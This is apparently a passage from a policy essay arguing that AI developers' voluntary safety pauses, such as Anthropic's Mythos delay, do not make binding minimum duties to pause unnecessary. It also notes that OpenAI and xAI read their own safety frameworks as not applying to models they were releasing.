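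Anthropic's delays are harder to explain this way, because no incident prompted them. The Mythos delay is the strongest case for trusting discretion, since it lasted about four months and, according to Amodei, used up much of a lead. But the company chose when each delay began and what would end it. None resembled the years-long pause that Karnofsky feared under the old policy, and nobody has yet seen a developer with full discretion accept a loss of that size.

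The public record also probably makes companies look more willing to pause than they are, because a developer has much more reason to announce a pause than to disclose that it considered one and decided against it. Suppose staff at several companies asked for a pause 20 times in a year and executives agreed six times. Outsiders might hear about all six pauses and none of the 14 refusals. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute became public only because OpenAI explained its reading of the framework in the system card and a watchdog group noticed.

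The companies could have made every one of the voluntary pauses even under a fixed duty to stop in certain cases, so the pauses are not an argument against a binding minimum. Such a duty limits only the freedom to do less than it requires. OpenAI and xAI used that freedom when each decided that an inconvenient requirement did not apply to the model it was releasing.

Anthropic could make its current delay more informative by giving an outside evaluator a list of the security and alignment goals it must meet before pretraining starts. If some goals were still unmet in January and a rival was already selling a new model, the evaluator could report whether Anthropic waited.
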